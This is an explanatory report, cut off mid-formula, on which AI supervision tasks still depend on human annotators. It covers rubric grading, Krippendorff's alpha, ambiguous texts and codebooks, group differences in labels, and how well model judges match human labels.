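# Tasks That Still Depend on Human Annotators and Judgement, and What They Imply for Automating AI Supervision

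## What human annotators do and how their agreement is measured

Developers rely partly on human judgement to train, test and monitor AI systems. Much of this human work is annotation, which means attaching a label, score or comment to a piece of data for use in training, testing or analysis. An annotator might mark a social media post as hateful, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or check whether an AI system followed a company's refund policy. Other people write the rules that annotators follow, or decide cases where annotators disagree. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do a large share of these tasks. Which tasks still depend on people at the end of 2026, and why, matters for AI supervision, which means setting standards for AI systems, grading and monitoring their behaviour, and deciding how to respond.

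### One chatbot answer and the work around it

In response to a user who describes acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, advises calling 119 (the ambulance number in Japan), not driving, and consulting a telephone triage line. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) graded this answer twice, each time with a different rubric (a list of separate criteria against which a grader assesses one piece of work). The answer scored 0.51 out of 1 with the first rubric and 0.84 with the second.

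The lower score came from a machine translation of a rubric in HealthBench, a test set for which physicians wrote criteria for individual health conversations. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, so the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. It also penalised the answer for leaving out aspirin. Each criterion carries positive points for desirable content or negative points for errors, and the score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total. The criterion about calling an ambulance was worth nine points. None of the 54 answers that 18 models gave to this user met the translated version of that criterion, while 48 met the version adapted for Japan.

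Writing the rubric is a case of *setting the standard*. For large collections of text, the standard is usually a codebook, a set of written rules for which label applies to which case. The codebooks in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) define the topic and the categories, and give the rules for classifying and the exact wording of the labels. An AI developer may also write a standard for nearly everything a model does. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses its Model Spec to state intended behaviour clearly enough to train toward it and evaluate against it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the company's models follow the document. The standard is therefore set before training, and again whenever a developer revises its view of good behaviour.

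Someone then has to *apply the standard to cases*. A grader reads the chest-pain answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. During training, graders often also produce preference labels, which record which of two outputs a person or a model judged better. Developers use these labels to train a model toward the preferred kind of output. After release, graders decide whether a system broke a rule. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of AI systems or people. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, such as a rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. Developers use model judges because human annotation is slow and expensive, while grading may have to run continuously during training.

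Two people with the same rubric may still reach different verdicts, so someone must *settle disputed cases*. In the Japanese project, two physicians independently judged whether chatbot answers met the criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared items. A group centred on the physician co-authors ruled on the rest. This produced a set of reference labels, which count as correct when someone scores a human or model annotator. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a similar routine for 120 episodes in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had to follow a written policy. The two annotators could not see any automated verdict, and each settled label came with a written justification. Developers need this role when they build test sets, and also in monitoring, when a case turns up that the rules do not cover.

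People create reference labels for a limited set of cases, the validation sample, to estimate how often an automated judge is wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses such a sample to estimate how often a judge passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones, and then accounts for both kinds of error. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and passes 80% of a large batch. If p is the share of answers in the batch that are good, then 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.80, so p is about 0.77. People should check a sample wherever a model judge replaces them, because the judge's errors would otherwise affect training and monitoring unnoticed.

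The last role is *taking responsibility for a decision*, such as releasing a model, shutting down an agent or acting on medical advice. The person who does this may never have labelled anything. Hisada and colleagues let GPT-5.5 draft the adapted criteria but gave physicians the final say. A developer can automate one of these five roles without changing the other four.

### Why annotators disagree

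Sometimes one of the two annotators has made an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tired or distracted person who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true in one session and false in the next. Errors can also be stable, as when an annotator without medical knowledge rejects the same true claim about vitamin D every time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work on four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time, though some of those reversals may well have been on items where either label was defensible.

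Careful annotators can disagree because a rule is unclear. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, it was unclear whether an AI agent complies with a policy if it takes a wrong step and then corrects it. The two annotators met, decided that only the final state counts, and judged the episodes again separately. Rewriting the rules can help a good deal. In one of 14 classification tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, a clearer codebook raised agreement among three coders from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Categories may also be too fine to apply consistently. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts what chatbots do with a claim after a user objects to it. With four categories, a model judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, which was not very well (0.52 against 0.54). Where the two human annotators agreed, the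 judge matched them in only 44.9% of cases. This rose to 85.2% when the four categories were reduced to two, keeping the claim or dropping it.

Annotators also disagree because they read a text differently or hold different values, and rewording the rules can remove this disagreement only by choosing a side. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where grammar alone does not settle whether the bird or the cage can talk. Preference labels also depend on values, since one annotator may care most about accuracy and another about brevity or empathy. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends that researchers record and analyse disagreement on tasks where annotators must rely on their own beliefs and experience. Researchers call such legitimate disagreement label variation. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal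 to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The remaining cases may not all come from differences in values, because unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. The major public preference datasets hold either one annotator's choice or a merged one, so researchers cannot recover the disagreement from them.

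Finding out why annotators disagree takes extra work. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asked annotators to explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations, including their own, were valid. It counts a label as an error when the annotator who gave it no longer stands by the reason. An agreement score alone shows how much annotators disagree, but not whether the disagreement comes from errors.

### Krippendorff's alpha

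The obvious measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of cases on which two people give the same label. It misleads when a label is rare, because two people who say no almost every time will agree almost every time, whatever they are reading. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

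where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the cases. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The value falls below 0 when annotators disagree more than chance would predict. For two coders and a yes-or-no label, the formula becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o₀₁ / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the total number of labels, o₀₁ is the number of texts on which the coders disagreed, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels.

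Suppose two coders label 100 texts. Both say no on 88, both say yes on 4, and they split on 8, so their raw agreement is 92%. Together they have produced 200 labels. The no labels number 88 × 2 + 8 = 184, and the yes labels 4 × 2 + 8 = 16. Alpha is therefore

α = 1 − (199 × 8) / (184 × 16) = 1 − 1,592 / 2,944 ≈ 0.46

Two coders who assigned the same 184 noes and 16 yeses at random would agree on about 85% of the texts. The real coders did only seven percentage points better, out of a possible fifteen. If yes and no had been equally common, with both coders answering no on 46 texts, both answering yes on 46, and the same 8 disagreements, alpha would have been 0.84.

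Content analysts, who code texts for research, commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. By that convention, one dataset would fail and the other would pass, though both have the same eight disagreements. When a label is rare and the sample is small, a single text can also change alpha considerably. If both annotators had said yes to one of the eight disputed texts, alpha would have risen from 0.46 to 0.55. High raw agreement can accompany a low alpha in real data too. One task that Nakamura and colleagues repeated had raw agreement of 90% and an alpha of 0.37. The two physicians in Japan agreed on only 75.6% of items, yet reached 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, a related chance-corrected score for two annotators. Improving a labelling rule can also change how much agreement is expected by chance. After the annotators of AI agents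 settled how to treat corrected missteps, both said "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

A high alpha does not make the labels correct, since coders can share a mistake.

### What a score against human labels can show

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model's label differs from a person's, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both answers. An accuracy score against human labels counts all three as model errors. If five of 100 reference labels are wrong, a flawless model scores 95, and a model that copies every human mistake scores 100. No score on such a test can show that a model is better than the labels, because the labels themselves would always score 100.

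*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates this limit for one task, deciding whether a speaker in a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn. By its estimate, 97.1% of the test labels are right, so accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. The estimate rests on 197 clips scored by one listener, who found on a second hearing that three of their labels were wrong. The best model reached 86.13%, well below the limit. For ambiguous tasks, the limit can be much lower. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, warn that pushing a model's agreement past the limit risks fitting the noise and personal biases in the human labels. They estimate the limit by giving the same instructions to two annotators who had no part in the reference labels.

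Hisada and colleagues tested nine model graders against their final labels, and the best scored 0.851 on an agreement measure where 1 is perfect. All nine scored above the 0.756 agreement between the two physicians, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the physicians were compared with each other rather than with the final labels. Whenever the physicians disagreed on a met-or-not-met item, one of them must have matched the final label. If the group kept the labels the physicians agreed on, the average physician matched the final label on 75.6% plus half of 24.4%, or about 88%, of the shared items. That figure somewhat favors the physicians, since their own labels helped determine the final ones. The best graders seem to have performed at roughly the level of one physician.

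With extra assumptions, agreement rates can put limits on accuracy even when nobody can observe the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this approach to compare a model with the average annotator. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average pairwise agreement. With many annotators who agree with each other on 81% of items, that ceiling is 90%. Suppose the model agrees with the majority label on 93% of items. If, wherever the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the mistake, its accuracy is at least 93%, and it beats the average annotator. This conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption, which may not hold for a model that learned from human labels, because it may have learned the mistakes as well. The result also compares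 the model with the average annotator, not with the majority label.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that one human label per output is generally not enough to determine a model's true accuracy when the human's reliability is unknown. Repeated labels or expert rulings can make it possible to determine that accuracy, at extra cost.

### Five reasons a task may stay with people

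Seeing a person do a task reveals very little about why it has not been automated. There are five possible reasons, and they call for different remedies. The middle column of the table gives a hypothetical example of each for the chest-pain answer.

| Reason | What it could look like | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models cannot do the task | A model judge misses a dangerous omission that physicians catch | A more capable model |
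| No agreed answer exists | Good physicians differ on how to weigh urgency against reassurance | A clearer rule, or a person with the authority to choose |
| Checking the model costs too much | Physicians must review so many verdicts that they might as well grade by hand | Cheaper checks, or more cases to spread the cost over |
| The law requires a person | A statute reserves the decision to a licensed doctor | New legislation |
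| An institution prefers a person | A hospital wants a named doctor to sign | A change of policy |

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a pilot study in astronomy in which two human raters reached a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other. The models' agreement makes them look fairly reliable, but there was no stable human reference to check their ratings against. A stronger model would not have fixed this, because the problem was the lack of an agreed answer rather than a lack of ability.

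Whether a model judge saves human work depends on how many answers need grading, because annotators still have to check a sample. Estimating an error rate of around 15% to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 540 randomly chosen cases. With two annotators per case, that is nearly 1,100 judgements, not counting the work of resolving disagreements. For a project with 600 answers, a model judge saves almost no human work. For one with a million, the sample is a tiny fraction of the answers, though a new one is needed whenever the tasks or the models change.

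Tasks often depend on humans for several reasons at once, and a study's design can hide which ones apply. In the Japanese project, specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, and physicians made the final decisions because the researchers chose to give them that role. Hisada and colleagues also report that changes to the criteria's point weights depended on physicians. But they had instructed GPT-5.5 not to change the weights, so we can't tell from this finding whether physicians were needed because the model couldn't do the work or only because the researchers didn't let it.

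## Tests on ambiguous texts that divide people and models

Researchers can tell a model's mistakes from ambiguity in the text or the rule by checking whether careful people disagree about the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues did this with yes-or-no questions from 14 published political science studies.

### Disagreement on the same texts

The questions ranged from concrete ones, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, to vague ones, such as whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive language. For each study, the researchers drew 100 texts at random and prepared a new codebook, because most of the original ones were unpublished. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, labelled every text, as did 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026, using the same codebooks. The researchers worked separately and never discussed difficult cases,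 because the models would not have had access to anything they agreed on. In addition, 165 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, each labelled 20 texts from a single task.

The students agreed with each other far more on some tasks than on others. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for attacks on opponents and −0.02 for emotive language. Only one of the 14 tasks reached the usual threshold of 0.8, and only two more passed 0.667. The table separates the seven tasks with the highest agreement from the other seven.

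| | Clearer tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between most models and the students | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match the third student when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match the third student when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when the students are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the students are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

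On the clearer tasks, most models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. Agreement fell for both people and models on the harder tasks. Only Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did clearly worse. Some models agreed with the students more than the students agreed among themselves, but that need not mean these models read better. If each student gives an unusual answer on different texts, a model that always gives the most common answer will match each of them more often than they match each other, even if no answer is right.

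The percentages in the table come from a leave-one-out test. The researchers set aside one of the three students and counted a text as clear if the other two agreed on its label and ambiguous if they disagreed. They then checked whether each model gave the same label as the student they had set aside, and repeated this for each student. In each round, the labels used to identify ambiguous texts were therefore separate from those used to score the models. On ambiguous texts, the models did only modestly better than a coin toss, which would match the third student half the time.

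The last two rows show how much the models disagreed with each other. If p is the share of models that answer yes, the measure is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, it is 0.26 when two disagree with the rest, which is close to the average for texts that split the students. That average was about three times the average for texts on which the students were unanimous. When the researchers made small changes to the prompt, most models also changed their labels more often on texts that divided the students.

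Another explanation for this pattern is that a text may have a correct answer that readers lack the knowledge to find. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by recruiting five specialists for two of the tasks, one on climate change as a security threat and one on the conditions of World Bank loans. For each task, the specialists labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group but only 60% of the time on the second. Expertise therefore did not resolve the disagreement, although the test covered only 40 texts.

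Crowd workers were much less consistent, agreeing with each other only 60% of the time on the easy texts in these two tasks. Across all 14 tasks, the models' alpha with the students was about 0.13 higher than the crowd workers'. For this kind of labelling, researchers have little reason on quality grounds to prefer crowd workers to a recent model.

The students had no training in the tasks, did no pilot coding and never reconciled their labels, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. The test therefore shows that recent models can match attentive readers with a general background in the field, not that they can match trained coders. Some further checks suggest that the students were still a fair benchmark. When Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise with detailed codebooks from other researchers, the students' alphas on two of the tasks were 0.51 and 0.55, compared with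 0.45 and 0.56 for the original coders. The better models agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders had agreed with each other. In another dataset, on political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original labels better (0.64 and 0.67) than the students did (0.46), but the dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen some of its labels during training.

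### Texts that do not settle the question

In these tasks everybody had to answer yes or no, even if the text didn't settle the matter. A good annotator should say when there isn't enough information to decide. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used 1,930 short sentences containing a pronoun to test whether models do this. In about half of them, the wording favours one reading. For example, in "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", "he" is probably Matthew. In the others, such as "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", the pronoun could refer to either person.

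When the prompt contained only the sentence and a question about it, Llama 3.1 70B named the favoured person in 90% of the clear sentences but reported the ambiguity in only 4% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o scored 88% and 23%. Prompts that raised the possibility of ambiguity produced the opposite failure. With one of them, GPT-4o reported ambiguity in 99.6% of the ambiguous sentences but named the right person in only 5% of the clear ones, presumably because it called most of those ambiguous too. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better at both tasks together. With the prompt that balanced them best, it reported 73% of the ambiguities and answered 42% of the clear sentences correctly.

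People recognised ambiguity in 78% of the ambiguous sentences and answered 77% of the clear ones correctly, but the scoring was generous. They answered on a five-point scale, and "probably Matthew" counted as correct for a clear sentence and as a sign of doubt for an ambiguous one. If only "definitely" had counted as correct, they would have answered 51% of the clear sentences correctly. Even so, people changed their answers a good deal between the two kinds of sentence, while the models barely changed theirs on the same scale. Shore and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident guesses, and expect models to improve quickly once it stops doing so. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

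More recent evidence on pronouns comes mostly from cases with a settled answer. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had people and models decide whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one particular person. Hartmann supplied the reference labels, after reaching a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83 with a colleague, and removed comments that were fully ambiguous. The 73 human participants labelled 48 comments each, and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt labelled the full set.

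On comments that do have an answer, people as a group no longer have an advantage over models. The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among 48 students and crowd workers with a declared background in language reached 86.2%, and twenty people whom Hartmann selected for their high scores averaged 78.5%. One student scored 95.7%, higher than every model. The comments this student labelled seem to have been harder than average, since the best model score that Hartmann lists for them is 89.9%. But the student's score reflects only about two errors on 48 comments and was the highest of 73, so luck may have helped. Hartmann projects that in ordinary text, where plural uses are far more common, the best model would be right 98.6% of the time and the selected people 92.3%.

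The study also provides mixed evidence on whether models can detect when they lack information. On comments that made sense only to someone who had read the surrounding discussion, GPT-5 did worse with access to that discussion than without it. In one run, it looked up the discussion for 106 comments, but Hartmann judged that only 28 of them required it. Hartmann concludes that models still struggle to assess ambiguity and classify at the same time, and recommends separating the two steps. On the comments that people also labelled, however, GPT-5 did slightly better when it could request the discussion (93.1%) than when it couldn't (90.7%), and Kimi K3 came first among the models while deciding when to search.

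Running several models is one way around this problem. In the political science tasks, no model could answer "unclear", but the models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree. Running a single model repeatedly can also reveal ambiguity, though how well this works depends on the model.

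### Faults in the rule

The rewritten codebook that raised the students' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64 covered advice that officials gave US presidents during Cold War crises. Annotators had to decide whether each text was mainly about politics or military matters, and many texts dealt with both. The new codebook had clearer definitions, guidance on mixed cases and four worked examples. For instance, a text about the opponent's domestic politics or will to fight counts as political, even if it gives military reasons for them.

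The students labelled the same 100 texts a second time, and one of them had written the new codebook, so practice may explain part of the gain. Several models reached an agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, but a model's agreement with people can rise simply because the people have become more consistent. The crowd workers provide cleaner evidence because the researchers randomly assigned them either the old or the new codebook for the same 20 texts. Those with the new codebook disagreed less with each other, although their agreement with the students did not clearly improve. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

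Higher agreement doesn't always mean better labels. A rule that any text containing the word "government" is political would produce almost perfect agreement, but the labels would no longer measure what the researcher cares about. The same goes for a rule that every unclear text gets a "no". Anyone revising a codebook therefore has to keep checking it against the purpose of the labels.

Annotators can also expose a fault in a rule that its author missed. Hartmann's instructions listed "everyone" and "no one" as plural but also described statements that apply to all members of a class as generic. Many people followed the general description or went by the singular verb that these words take. Their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. Models tended to follow the instructions as written, so they scored higher but did not reveal the inconsistency. The fault explains little of the gap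 between people and models, though. If "generic" had counted as correct on the three affected comments, the selected people's average would have risen only from 78.5% to 79.7%.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither human nor machine labels of evaluative language in TED talks were reliable enough to train a classifier. Twenty-four language students, who had trained for a semester, first decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or assessed a thing. Agreement among the students, measured by alpha, averaged 0.38 on the first decision and between 0.19 and 0.23 on the three categories. Three models' agreement with a senior researcher was between 0.30 and 0.35 on the first decision and between 0.23 and 0.47 on the categories. On every category, the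 models came closer to the researcher's labels than the students did.

This only appears to contradict the political science results. The students' labels there were also unreliable on the harder tasks, with an alpha of 0.28, and a model can equal people at a task that nobody does consistently. It is also unclear how far the findings on TED talks would extend to better conditions, because the standard was one researcher's labels on 440 sentences, all the annotators were non-native speakers of English, and the three open models were well behind the best of 2026.

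The guidelines also did not specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. One student labelled the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of a thing, and another labelled it as a judgement of behaviour. The sentence literally assesses the years, but it may also imply criticism of the people who lived through them. Imamovic and colleagues advise future projects to specify this in the guidelines and to have annotators mark the words on which they base each label. They did not test revised guidelines, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement would remain.

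Xu and colleagues propose a rough way to estimate how much a better model would help in such cases. Their method applies to labels on an ordered scale, such as essay grades. They compare the model's error rate, m, with the error rate, h, of people who receive the same instructions, and attribute m × h / (h + m) to the task. If the model is one grade off on 20% of essays and people are one grade off on 10%, the method attributes about 6.7 percentage points of the model's error rate to ambiguity in the task and the other 13.3 to the model. This split is partly arbitrary, because the formula would attribute half of the errors to the model even if people made the same errors on the same 20% of essays.

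### A range in place of one correct label

Some texts remain ambiguous however good the codebook is. Researchers usually give them a label anyway, but Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving them open and reporting a range. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of N texts deserves a "yes". Let Yᵢ be 1 if text i has the label "yes" and 0 if it has the label "no", and let Aᵢ be 1 if a careful reader could defend either label. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper bound counts every one as a yes:

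(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ ≤ share ≤ (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

If 24 of 200 speeches are ambiguous and 50 of the other 176 are labelled "yes", the share of "yes" speeches lies between 25% (50/200) and 37% (74/200). The width of this range, 12 percentage points, is the share of speeches that are ambiguous. Unlike an ordinary margin of error, it won't shrink as the researcher labels more speeches of the same kind. It would shrink if a clearer rule settled some of the ambiguous cases.

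Ambiguity can distort a comparison even more. For example, two groups of countries might each give 100 speeches, 12 of them ambiguous. If 30 of the first group's clear speeches and 22 of the second group's have the label "yes", the first group seems to be eight points ahead. But the labels chosen for the ambiguous speeches could put it anywhere from 20 points ahead (42 against 22) to four points behind (30 against 34).

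The task on climate change had a similar result. An earlier study of UN speeches had found that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other states to present climate change as a security threat, and small island states less likely. The students reviewed 200 passages chosen at random from 4,525 and classed 24 as ambiguous. A typical borderline passage calls climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but doesn't mention the Security Council. Choosing different defensible labels for such passages could even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Two standard methods gave much more precise estimates, but only because they assumed that every passage had one correct label.

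People don't have to read every text to calculate the range. Disagreement among models can flag the texts that are probably ambiguous, and people can then correct the count by reading a random sample. The sample is necessary because models may agree on a text that people would consider ambiguous. Suppose the models flag 100 texts out of 1,000, and people read a random 200. If 20 texts in the sample are flagged but people find 24 ambiguous, the flagged count is four too low. Each text in the sample represents five in the collection, so the estimate rises by 20, to 120 ambiguous texts.

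One weakness of the method is that someone has to decide which readings are defensible, and careful people may disagree about that too. In the climate task, all three students gave an opinion, and one of them made the final decision on the contested passages. Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another label, because missing ambiguous texts may make the range too narrow. However, marking too many may make it too wide to be useful.

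The same calculation could help monitor AI systems. If 2% of an AI agent's actions clearly broke a company's policy and another 3% were open to dispute, the violation rate would be between 2% and 5%. The company would need a clearer policy to narrow that range, because a more capable model judge could not determine which reading the company intended.

### Writing and repairing the rule

Nakamura and colleagues recommend a workflow in which people do most of their work before the bulk of the labelling begins. People define the concept, write the codebook and try it on a small random sample. Several models then label further samples, and people review the texts on which the models disagree. They revise the codebook until clearer wording no longer resolves the disagreements, and the models then label the rest of the collection. In the climate task, people reviewed about 4% of the passages. The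 researchers found that once a codebook is clear, prompting techniques such as assigning the model a role matter little compared with explicit rules.

GPT-5.5 drafted the original 14 codebooks from the published articles, and the researchers checked and corrected every part. For the task on Cold War advice, one of the researchers then wrote the more detailed codebook that raised agreement. The study did not test whether a model could have written it. Hartmann likewise had models classify comments but did not ask them to find faults in the categories. The evidence shows that people still write and repair the rules in these projects, but not that only people can.

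Some of this work looks easy to hand over to a model, such as noticing that two instructions conflict or drafting examples of mixed cases. Choosing between reasonable definitions is harder to hand over. For example, whether a threat to human survival counts as a security threat, even if the speaker never mentions the Security Council, depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A model can propose a definition and explain its consequences, but the researcher still has to decide whether it fits the question the study should address.

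## Tests on judgements that vary between groups of people

Some labels depend on who the annotators are. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people rated more social media comments as toxic than others did. In a study of eight countries, people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful.

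### What codebooks and majority votes hide

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. People in one group gave their personal opinion. Pairs of people in this group agreed on 74% of posts on average, and the group scored 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators and corrects for chance. Another group followed detailed guidelines and reached 94% and 0.78. The last group received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed no better than the people who gave their own opinions (73% and 0.15).

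Because the assignment was random, the people with detailed guidelines probably had opinions as varied as everyone else's. They agreed because the guidelines specified which opinion to apply. In the task on Cold War advice, a clearer codebook fixed vague categories, but here the detailed guidelines replaced the views of 20 people with the view of whoever wrote the rules. A social media company needs this if it wants moderators to apply its own policy, and outsiders can read and contest a written rule. But a researcher who wants to know which posts people find hateful would learn very little from such labels.

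Majority votes can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten people, two of them from a minority group, label 100 posts as hateful or not hateful. Everyone agrees on 80 posts. The other 20 contain a phrase that both minority members recognise as a slur and the other eight people consider harmless, so the majority label for all 20 is "not hateful". A model that misses all 20 slurs but labels the other 80 posts correctly scores 100% against the majority labels, though in the minority members' view it is wrong on a fifth of the posts.

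The agreement score can't distinguish a consistent minority from scattered carelessness. Pairs of annotators agree about 93% of the time in this example, and they would agree just as often if the two dissenting votes on each of the 20 posts came from different careless people, because the score ignores who disagreed. A majority vote corrects carelessness well, but it removes a consistent minority just as thoroughly. Larger panels make this worse. If the minority is 20% of the population, its members form the majority of a random panel of three about 10% of the time, of a panel of five about 6% of the time, and of a very large panel almost never.

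Statistical tests of whether a model can replace an annotator may also overlook the minority. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws several people's labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many resamples of the data to allow for chance. By default, a model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by at most 10%, for example by lowering alpha from 0.50 to 0.45. When each model used its best prompt, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed.

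One of the datasets contains chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models passed on this dataset when the human labels came from the whole pool of annotators, but failed when the labels came only from Latinx annotators. A fail means that the data did not establish that the model was good enough, which is weaker than showing that it was worse than a person. Still, testing only against the whole pool would have missed these failures.

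### Models that label hate speech

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 comments in Bangla, a language with far less labelled data than English. Three graduate students chose one of six labels for each comment, such as violence, propaganda or not hateful, and their majority vote became the reference label. The prompt told the model it was an annotator with a certain identity, such as female, Muslim or journalist. The researchers then repeated the task with the opposite identity, such as "not female", and counted every changed label as a sign of bias. The table gives results for nine of the models.

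| Model | Labels that changed between "female" and "not female" | Kappa with the students' labels ("female" prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.9% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 2.3% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 2.2% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| o1 | 6.6% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.7% | 0.24 |

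GPT-3.5 Turbo did even worse with some other identities, changing 31% of its labels between the "journalist" and "not journalist" identities. The wording of the task also affected how well Qwen matched the students' labels. It scored 0.32 with a one-line instruction and 0.61 with a fuller one. A convincing explanation was not a sign of a correct label either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to the students' explanations, though Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that such scores tend to be high in general.

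Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), agreed with the students more than o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion came close to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. But the smallest Llama was nearly useless, and the larger DeepSeek model did far better than the smaller one. The sizes the study gives for OpenAI's and Google's models are also guesses. All 17 models were well behind the best ones by the time the study appeared, so it's a poor guide to what the best models can do in Bangla.

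The measure of bias also has a weakness, because it shows that an identity in the prompt affects the labels but not whether it brings them closer to that group's judgements. Llama 3.2 3B changed the fewest labels between the two gender prompts, although its labels barely matched the students'. And if women and men judge a comment differently, a model that answers first as one and then as the other should change its label.

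Poor labels might still be good enough to tell which of two systems is better. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) had three small open models label about 39,000 English and Spanish posts from three datasets for hate speech, without giving them a definition of it. Human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the dataset. Mistral Nemo's agreement with the human majority was only 0.30 to 0.34, and the other two models stayed below 0.06.

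The researchers then simulated hate speech detectors of varying quality by flipping different shares of the human labels at random. They ranked these detectors by the human labels and by each model's labels, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The rankings from Nemo's labels had a tau of about 0.95 or higher on all three datasets. Even Llama 3.1, whose labels were almost unrelated to the human ones, scored between 0.79 and 0.93. The DeepSeek model scored −0.75 on one English dataset, so its labels mostly ranked worse detectors above better ones.

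Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a detector is right on a share q of posts, a model judge is right on a share a, and their errors are unrelated. They give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, so the detector's score is

s = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)q

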